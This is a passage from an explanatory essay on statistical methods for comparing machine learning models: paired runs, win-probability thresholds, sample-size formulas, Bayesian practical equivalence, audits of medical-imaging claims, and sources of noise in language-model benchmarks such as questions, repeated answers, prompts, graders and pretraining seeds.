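Suppose both standard deviations are 1 point. If the runs are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points. If pairing gives the scores a correlation of 0.8, it falls to √0.4, or 0.63 points. To detect a true lead of 1 point with 5% error rates in both directions, a researcher would need about 22 independent runs of each method, but only about five pairs if the pairs are independent of one another. (The appendix to the 2021 paper gives the unpaired standard deviation as σ_A + σ_B, which would be 2 points here. That would be correct only if one method's good luck always coincided with the other's bad luck.)

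Most of the correlation between the two methods' scores probably comes from sharing the split, because a test set with many hard examples lowers both scores. Sharing the seed for the initial weights should add little, since training quickly magnifies any difference between two networks. Bouthillier and colleagues note that pairing the initial weights may not make sense when the architectures differ, but they recommend pairing whenever in doubt because it does no harm.

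Pairing also changes P(A>B) itself. If scores are normally distributed and A's true lead is 1 point, A wins 76% of independent runs but 94% of paired ones. To reach a threshold of γ = 0.75, A needs a true lead of about 0.95 points without pairing and 0.43 points with it. A larger test set has a similar effect because it reduces the noise in each score. The improvement that a given γ requires therefore depends on the experiment, and two laboratories that both use 0.75 may be applying different standards.

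### The simulated error rates

Bouthillier and colleagues tested their rule on simulated scores, with 50 runs per method. They drew the scores from normal distributions, using the variances they had measured on their five tasks, and varied the true P(A>B) from 0.4 to 1. They counted a verdict for A as a false positive if A was no better than B, and a failure to choose A as a false negative if P(A>B) was above 0.75.

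The rule was compared with two common practices, in which researchers choose method A only if its lead exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold was set at 2.0 standard deviations of a single score, to match the average improvement on Papers with Code.

| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method, fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
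| Share of wins in 50 runs, γ = 0.75 | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs missed more real improvements than using a single run, which seems odd until one converts the threshold into a probability. For independent normal scores with standard deviation σ, a true lead of Δ gives

P(A>B) = Φ(Δ / (√2 × σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 2.0σ corresponds to a P(A>B) of about 0.92, while 0.75 corresponds to a lead of only 0.95σ. With 50 runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.2σ, so a method with a true lead of 0.95σ will almost never show a lead of 2.0σ. A single pair of runs is so noisy that it exceeds the threshold by luck about 23% of the time. Averaging removes that luck, and the improvement goes undetected.

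The fixed threshold therefore explains the misses, as Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge, noting that a t-test avoids the problem by setting the threshold from the variance and the number of runs. Under the simulation's assumptions, a one-sided test at the 5% level would require an average lead of only 0.33σ and would detect a true lead of 0.95σ more than 99% of the time. The simulation is good evidence for adjusting the threshold to the noise, but it doesn't show that counting wins works better than comparing averages.

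The false-negative rates also depend on γ. A researcher who cares only about improvements of 2σ or more would count many of those misses as correct decisions. The 2021 paper describes a γ of 0.75 as representative of published improvements, but by the formula above, the average published improvement corresponds to 0.92.

The rule also worked fairly well with the fixed-tuning estimator, which takes much less compute. Its error rates were somewhat worse than with the ideal estimator, and Bouthillier and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the nominal rate.

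### Are 29 runs enough?

To choose the number of runs, Bouthillier and colleagues use a formula that Noether published in 1987:

N ≥ ((z_α + z_β) / (√6 × (γ − 0.5)))²

Here z_α and z_β are the normal quantiles for the accepted rates of false positives and false negatives. If both rates are 5%, each quantile is 1.645, so the numerator is 3.29. With γ = 0.75, the denominator is 2.45 × 0.25, or 0.61. The ratio is 5.37 and its square is 28.9, which rounds up to 29 runs. Detecting a smaller advantage takes far more runs, with 181 needed for γ = 0.6 and 722 for γ = 0.55.

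Noether's formula is for the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two independent groups. With 29 runs in each group, the test makes 841 comparisons, one for each pairing of a run of A with a run of B. Happ and colleagues warn that the formula estimates the variance as if the groups did not differ, so the sample size it gives can be too large or too small.

The 2021 rule instead compares each run of A with its one matching run of B, and a count of matched wins is the statistic of a different test, the sign test. According to CBU statistics Wiki's *Formulae for power analyses for one-sample t and sign tests*, Noether gave separate formulas for the two. The one for the sign test is easy to derive. If the methods are equally good, A's share of N wins has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). Using the same value when A is better gives

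N ≥ (z_α + z_β)² / (4 × (γ − 0.5)²)

which is 10.82/0.25, or 44 pairs after rounding up. An exact binomial calculation, which the 2021 paper does not make, confirms that 29 pairs are too few for the intended error rate. A needs 20 wins to pass, and a method that truly wins 75% of the time reaches 20 wins in about 83% of experiments. The rule would miss it 17% of the time instead of 5%.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs fewer pairs than the sign test because it also uses the size of each difference. It ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of A's wins with those of its losses. Shieh, Jan and Randles (2007), in *Power and sample size determinations for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, consider normal differences with a mean of 0.6 standard deviations, so A wins about 73% of the time. With the same 5% error rates, their most accurate method gives 32 pairs and Noether's simpler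 formula gives 40. The sign test formula gives 54.

All these numbers, and the bootstrap in the 2021 rule, depend on the pairs being independent, but random splits of one dataset overlap, so their results are correlated. The usual approximation for 80-20 splits is a correlation of 0.2 between the differences on any two splits. If two methods are equally good on average over datasets and their differences are normally distributed with that correlation, each method has about a 21% chance of winning at least 20 of 29 splits, compared with 3% if the splits were independent.

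Running more splits eventually helps because the interval narrows around the observed share, so A has to win more than γ = 75% of the splits to pass. Under the same assumptions, that happens by chance about 9% of the time, which is still too often. This problem could not appear in the 2021 simulation, which drew the ideal estimator's scores independently. For a claim about new data, the corrected t-test from the previous section is safer than a bootstrap over splits.

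### When the usual winner has the lower average

The method that wins more often can have the lower average score. Suppose method X scores 61% in 19 of 20 runs but fails to learn in the other and scores 30%, while method Y always scores 60%. X wins 95% of the time, yet its average is 59.45%. The 2021 rule would favour X even though Y has the higher average.

The Yelp experiment by Eve and colleagues, where occasional failed runs lowered XLM-RoBERTa's average, is a real example. With 3,000 reviews for training and validation, BERT's average accuracy was 0.56 points higher, a statistically significant difference over 50 study sets (p = 0.037), but XLM-RoBERTa won most single splits. With 1,000 reviews, BERT was better by both criteria, leading by 2.9 points on average and winning 68% of single splits.

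The average is the better criterion for someone who will run a pipeline many times without supervision and is affected by every error, because the errors from rare failed runs add up. The share of wins suits someone who will train once and only wants to know which method is more likely to score higher, by whatever margin. If the user restarts failed runs, the restarts are part of the pipeline, and a fair benchmark should allow both methods to use them. Researchers can report the average, the share of wins and the worst scores from the same set of runs.

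### Choosing a method and proving it better

A laboratory that has to pick one of two methods can choose the one with the higher average, even if the difference is not significant. Eve and colleagues found that this choice was right much more often than the difference was significant. On PatchCamelyon, with study sets of 800 images, WideResNet101 was about 4 points less accurate than each of two other networks. Its average accuracy over 20 splits was lower than that of both networks in all 50 study sets. The corrected t-test on the same 20 splits was significant in only 32% of the study sets for one comparison and 26% for the other.

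Across the three networks and five dataset sizes, 14 comparisons had a clear true winner. In nine of them, the test did not detect the winner after 20 splits in any of the 50 study sets. The test was conservative, giving false positives in under 3% of cases on average when Eve and colleagues compared each network with itself. More splits did not improve its power, because the corrected standard error cannot fall below a certain value.

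More splits help rank methods correctly. In a simulation, Eve and colleagues ranked three versions of ExtraTrees, with 2, 20 and 200 trees, where more trees are always better. To recover the full order 95% of the time, they needed about a tenth as much data with ten splits as with one. The 95% interval for this reduction was a factor of 7 to 17.

A researcher who publishes a claim that A is better needs stronger evidence than a laboratory that is only choosing which method to use. If the corrected test is not significant after 20 splits, the most useful next step is to collect more data. A non-significant result does not show that the methods are equally good, because the test misses many real differences.

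### Bayesian comparison and practical equivalence

A Bayesian analysis can give a probability that two methods are practically equal. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes what values the unknown quantities might have, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. Szymański and Gorman's *Is the Best Better?* (2020) applied this approach to the six part-of-speech taggers from Gorman and Bedrick's study.

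They first chose a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, which was about 0.2 percentage points either way for the share of words tagged correctly. They ran ten-fold cross-validation 20 times on each of the two corpora, which gave each tagger 200 scores per corpus. Their statistical model treats the differences within a corpus as correlated, because the training sets overlap. It treats each corpus's average difference as a draw from a wider population of datasets.

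They then drew 50,000 samples from the posterior. For each sample, they calculated which of three outcomes was most likely on a new dataset: the first tagger is better, the second is better, or the difference falls within the region of practical equivalence. For Stanford and LAPOS, practical equivalence was the most likely outcome in 82% of the samples, which agrees with the lack of a consistent winner on random splits. On words that did not occur in the training data, Stanford being better was the most likely outcome in 77%.

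A sample counts fully towards equivalence whether equivalence has a 51% or a 99% chance in that sample, so these percentages are not quite the chance of each outcome on a new dataset.

Flair was significantly more accurate than NLP4J on all 20 random splits of both corpora, but it was better in only 80% of the samples from the Bayesian model. The random splits tested whether Flair's lead holds within each corpus, while the model also accounts for the possibility that the order changes on a new corpus. Two corpora give little information about that, especially when both consist of financial news and share many articles. TnT, the oldest and least accurate tagger, was ahead of Flair in 16% of the samples. Szymański and Gorman state that their estimates are valid only if the datasets are a representative sample of a coherent population.

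A region of practical equivalence has an advantage over γ because it is in the units of the score. Suppose A is truly 0.05 points better than B. With a very large test set and stable training, A could win nearly every run and exceed a γ of 0.75, but the difference would still fall within a region of 0.2 points. The researcher has to choose the region sensibly, though. Szymański and Gorman set theirs to match the width of a 95% confidence interval so they could compare their results with the earlier study. For other work, they recommend basing it on how much human annotators disagree, or on the size of error that would not harm a later task.

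### Several datasets and many contestants

A claim that A is better in general needs results from several datasets. In 2006, Demšar recommended comparing two methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and three or more with the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset. Both tests treat each dataset as one observation. As Bouthillier and colleagues point out, machine learning papers often use only three to five datasets, which gives these tests very little power. With five datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value of the signed-rank test is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so even if A wins on all five, the result is not significant at the 5% level.

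Dror and colleagues proposed in 2017 to accept a method if it improves on every dataset, with a correction for the number of tests. Bouthillier and colleagues consider this better for a few datasets and Demšar's approach better for many. Suppose method A is better on every dataset and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the tests are independent, A would pass all five about a third of the time, but all 20 only about 1% of the time. The correction would lower these chances further.

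The best score among many methods is partly luck, as it is among many seeds. If 100 equally good methods each have independent noise of 0.3 points, the winner will score about 0.75 points above the average. Contestants usually share a test set, so the real effect would be smaller. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest raising γ to allow for multiple comparisons. Widening the confidence intervals would be more usual, because γ expresses how large a difference matters, which does not depend on the number of contestants. They also accept that choosing a winner among hundreds of entries is somewhat arbitrary, and recommend highlighting every method that is not clearly worse than the best one.

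Win probabilities may not produce a ranking. Suppose method A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, method B scores 1, 6 or 8, and method C scores 3, 5 or 7. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five, although all three average 5. Averages always give a consistent order, which makes them more practical for a leaderboard.

When training takes a lot of compute, racing can reduce the amount needed to compare many methods. Eve and colleagues describe this older technique, which drops a candidate from cross-validation as soon as it is almost certainly worse than a rival. However, racing treats the errors as independent, so it needs some adjustment when the splits overlap.

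### An audit of published claims

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, to check how well they supported claims that one method was better. Of these, 126 were about classifying images and 221 about segmentation (marking the outline of an organ or a tumour). More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test.

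The claimed improvements and the test sets were both small. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01 for both classification accuracy and the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

For 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers, the researchers had enough information to estimate the probability that the method ranked second was actually at least as good as the one ranked first. They call this the probability of a false claim. It can't exceed 50%, because the observed lead is always evidence in favour of the method ranked first.

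| Estimated probability of a false claim | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Above 30% | 58% | 25% |

A classification paper with a 10% probability of a false claim counts towards the 86%, although its claim is probably true, so 86% is not the proportion of claims that are false. Segmentation papers did better despite their smaller test sets because every pixel provides some information about performance, while a classified image is only right or wrong.

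The estimates depend on how often two methods succeed on the same images, which papers rarely report. Suppose classifier A gets 90% of 500 images right and B gets 89%, so A leads by five images. If A alone is right on 25 images and B alone on 20, the probability that B is at least as good is about 23%. The probability is higher if they disagree on more images, because chance can then more easily produce a lead of five.

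Christodoulou and colleagues took the missing value from other medical datasets, where both methods were right on a median of 67% of images. Two classifiers this accurate must both be right on at least 79%, so 67% is impossible here. In such cases, the researchers used the nearest possible value, which here would be 79%. That implies the two classifiers never got the same image wrong, which is unrealistic because some images are hard for every method. Using 79% raises the estimated probability from 23% to 31%.

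This problem doesn't change the main conclusion. The probability in the example would fall below 5% only if the two classifiers disagreed on no more than seven of the 500 images. The researchers also repeated their analysis with higher and lower levels of agreement and reached the same conclusion.

Other simplifications probably make the published claims look better than they are. The calculation treats both models as fixed, so it includes test-set noise but not the variation from training. It also doesn't account for researchers who may have tried several versions of their own method on the test set and reported the best, or tuned their method more carefully than its rivals.

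Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a classification paper would need a test set of about 4,000 images to support a lead of 0.01, at least eight times the median size. A segmentation paper would need about 620 images, ten times the median.

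## What can be varied when a model cannot be retrained?

Researchers can use new splits and seeds only if they can retrain the model. Bouthillier and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their framework does not apply to ready-made models, such as those bought through an API (an online service that answers requests from other programs) or entered in a competition. They said that only the test data can vary in those cases.

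That exception now covers most evaluation of large language models. Pretraining costs too much to repeat, so a developer usually does it once, then sells access to the model or publishes its weights. Anyone who tests the model, like the hospital in the first section, needs to know how good that particular model is.

With a language model, more than the test data can vary. The model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it can get a question right once and wrong the next time, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time. The tester also chooses the wording of the prompt and, for free-text answers, a grader, which is often another language model.

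### Which noise can repeated answers remove?

Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each one m times. Let p_i be the probability that it answers question i correctly, and p the average of p_i over all the questions that could have been on the test. A single answer to question i scores 1 or 0 and has variance p_i(1 − p_i), so the average of m answers has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/m. Questions also differ in difficulty, which adds the variance of p_i itself. Call this between-question variance B, and call the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the within-question variance, W. If the questions are independent draws, averaging over them divides both by n, and the variance of the score is

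B/n + W/(nm)

B equals E(p_i²) − p², and W equals p − E(p_i²), so they add up to p(1 − p). With one answer per question, the formula therefore reduces to the binomial one.

For 30 questions, one answer per question and 70% accuracy, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.21/30), or 8.4 points. Repeated answers reduce it by an amount that depends on how much of the 0.21 is B, the variance between questions, and how much is W, the variance between answers to the same question. If the model always solves 70% of such questions and never solves the rest, W is zero and repeated answers don't reduce the standard deviation. If it has a 70% chance on every question, B is zero, and 64 answers per question reduce the standard deviation to 1.0 point.

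Most models fall in between. Suppose the model always solves 50% of the questions of this kind, never solves 10%, and solves each of the other 40% half the time. Then B is 0.11 and W is 0.10.

| Answers per question | Standard deviation over new sets of 30 questions | Standard deviation over reruns of the same 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 64 | 6.1 points | 0.7 points |
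| No limit | 6.1 points | 0 |

A researcher who only reruns the test measures only the variation in the last column. After 64 answers per question, the score looks accurate to within a point, but a different set of 30 questions could easily move it by six. Training with many seeds on one official split understates the uncertainty in the same way. Treating ten answers to each of 30 questions as 300 independent results also understates it, giving a standard deviation of 2.6 points instead of 6.3.

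The spread between reruns is the right error bar if only the benchmark's own questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are published or a set of important open problems (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Wang also shows that W is best estimated question by question. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, this estimate had about 500 times less variance than one based on the spread of the five total scores.

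### Thirty problems from a mathematics contest

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. One set was the 2024 AIME, a contest with 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. They ran every model with 20 seeds, which affected only the generated answers.

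They put the standard deviation between seeds at 5 to 15 points. Fifteen points is too high for the AIME, because the standard deviation between runs on 30 questions cannot exceed 9.1 points if the model's answers to different questions are independent. In their main results, which use ten seeds per model, the largest standard deviation on the 2024 AIME is 8.9 points.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. At that accuracy, the binomial formula gives a total standard deviation of 8.3 points. Subtracting the between-run variance from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of about 6.7 points due to the choice of questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small, but averaging over ten would reduce the total standard deviation only from 8.3 to about 6.9 points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical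 Report* (2025) cautions that even two sets of five runs can give different results on the AIME.

Ten seeds were still enough to cast doubt on some published gains. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported improvements of 10–15% over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on several mathematics tests. In the new runs, three Open-RS versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on that test, improved robustly across tests.

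The test settings also mattered. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, moved some scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on five computer clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Random variation in the answers alone would typically produce a range of about 4 points across five such averages, so the hardware or its software probably had some effect.

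### Error bars for small tests

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values roughly follow a bell curve. In a position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions to see how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did badly on small tests.

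The Wilson interval worked well. It contains every true accuracy θ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error for n questions is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). For 21 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 52% to 83%, while the usual interval runs from 54% to 86%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely gives almost the same result as the Wilson interval. Either method corrects the error bar, but with 30 questions the interval is still about 31 points wide. Both methods assume independent questions with one answer each.

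### Questions that come in families

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or several versions of one problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this grouping on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school arithmetic problems into templates and fills them in with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer 100 problems and varied the number of templates they came from.

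| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, because their formula counts only the number of problems.

The earlier formula for correlated runs also applies to problems from the same family. If each family supplies V problems whose results have correlation ρ, the variance of the score is 1 + (V − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent problems, a factor that statisticians call the design effect. For these templates, ρ was about 0.74. The factor for ten problems per template is therefore 7.7, which makes 100 problems worth about 13 independent ones. (The measured increase was larger still, because the 100-template samples included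 a large share of all the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable.)

Families matter less when the tasks within them are more varied. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation ρ within a project was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from just two projects, instead of at random, raised the standard deviation of a typical system's score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks were about as precise as 26 drawn at random.

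A test with few families gives little information about how much families differ. On SWE-bench Verified, intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole projects covered the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Qiu therefore estimated ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same tasks, and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated tests when the score was plain accuracy. It worked less well when a question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

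### Two models on the same questions

Repeated answers are much more useful for comparing models. If models A and B answer the same n questions m times each, the variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(p_Ai − p_Bi)/n + (W_A + W_B)/(nm)

Pairing shrinks the first term by canceling the difficulty that the models share. Repeated answers shrink the second term, but pairing does not, because each model generates its answers independently.

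If A is the 70% model from the earlier example, and B differs only in solving the uncertain questions 60% of the time instead of 50%, B's true lead is 4 points. The table gives the standard deviation of the measured lead on 30 questions.

| | 1 answer per question | 64 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 11.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Same questions | 8.1 points | 1.3 points |

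The lead is visible only when pairing and averaging are combined. Real models usually differ less neatly, but Wang found the same pattern across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Without pairing or averaging, two models with about 50% accuracy on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval need a gap of 11 points to differ significantly. Either method reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

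In paired comparisons, answer noise was usually larger than question noise. Question noise was typically less than half as large as answer noise on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and about a sixth as large when comparing two models trained from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified. Their relative size depends on the temperature. At a low temperature on another programming test, question noise exceeded answer noise, although the total hardly changed.

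### Prompts and graders

The choice of prompt and grader adds errors that more questions cannot average out. If the claim is meant to hold for other reasonable prompts and graders, then a test with V prompts and J graders adds roughly

σ²_prompt/V + σ²_grader/J

to the variance, plus terms for interactions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had language models judge pairs of chatbot answers. With one prompt and one grader, the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons. The extra data had narrowed the interval around the verdict of one particular grader.

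Which choice matters most depends on the test. On 141 items from a safety test, differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge that needs no grader, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for 2.7%. However, Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that did not ask for a letter and so produced many cut-off answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

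Small tests can also make prompt effects hard to detect. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model scored 74% to 80% on 198 science questions across different prompts and temperatures, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also reports that prompts can matter much more for agents. An agent's prompt is part of its harness, the software that supplies the instructions and tools.

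Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using results for 17 models under six harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals understate the uncertainty in the ranking because they include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. For four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, these intervals do not overlap. When Messing added the variation from tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

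Asking a grader to mark the same answers again reveals little about whether its marks are right. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that nine of 12 essay graders were consistent enough to need only one run, yet each was wrong in its own direction. Changing the temperature of one grader in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) moved its agreement with the reference by at most 0.6 points, while changing the prompt format moved it by more than 5 points in one pairing of grader and model. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), agreement between runs generalises only to the prompt and grader used. A company that will always use the same prompt may not need to test others, but it still needs to check the grader against human marks.

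### What did pretraining seeds change?

A few groups have repeated pretraining itself, using models small enough to afford. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They tested the models on 13 benchmarks and concluded that the variation between seeds was generally well below the 95% interval from the choice of questions.

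That comparison is between one standard deviation and an interval that extends 1.96 standard deviations each way. On a common scale, the two are much closer, and the seeds mattered more on five of the 13 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard deviation from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
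| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

The MMLU figure partly reflects the format, since the models' answers were still no better than guesses when the task was to choose a letter. When the task was to complete the sentence with the right answer instead, the standard deviation between seeds fell to 0.22 points. Wang's comparisons of models trained with different seeds agree with the table, giving more significant differences than chance would produce on Natural Questions and fewer on HellaSwag.

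*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable.

### Where random splits still apply

Researchers often fine-tune a pretrained language model, train a classifier on its outputs, or train a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity). They can repeat these steps with new splits and seeds, and the earlier recommendations apply in full. The results still describe only that one pretrained model.

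Scores can still vary between seeds when a large model is frozen and only a small model, called a probe, is trained on top of it. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested models pretrained on satellite and other images, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the F1 score ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 points for probes and from 0.2 to 2.9 points for fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the fine-tuned models always chose the most probable next word, so the differences in scores between seeds came only from training.

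Developers also train small models to choose the data or design for a large one. These runs take little enough compute to repeat, but some benchmarks are too noisy to guide the choice. *Signal and Noise* compared 30 benchmarks on 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Decisions based on small models were more reliable on benchmarks where the differences between models were large relative to the noise. Averaging the scores of several saved versions of a model helped consistently, as did dropping noisy subtasks.

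### Splitting a fixed set of questions

Repeatedly splitting the questions does not improve the score of a finished model. Once the answers have been recorded, each question's result is the same whichever part it is in, so the average score over all possible parts of a given size is exactly the score on the full set.

Nor is the spread between parts automatically an error bar. If each part contains a fraction f of the n questions, and V is the variance of the results across questions, the scores of the parts have a standard deviation of

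√(V(1 − f)/(fn))

If a model scores 80% on a 500-question test, its accuracy on random halves has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same as the binomial standard deviation for the full test. The standard deviation is 0.9 points for parts of 400 questions and 3.6 for parts of 100, so a researcher could halve or double the error bar just by changing the size of the parts.

Splitting the test questions has other uses. Scores on random parts show how unreliable a shorter test would be. Splitting by subject shows whether one model leads in every subject. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that rankings on MMLU vary substantially from subject to subject. A researcher can also choose a prompt using one part and measure accuracy on the other, as in hyperparameter tuning.

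Related questions have to stay in the same part of such a split, just as images of one patient do. Qiu first split the arithmetic templates separately at each difficulty level, and found that most of the original problems used in the first part also appeared in the second part at another level. A researcher needs new questions to find out whether the model saw the test during pretraining.
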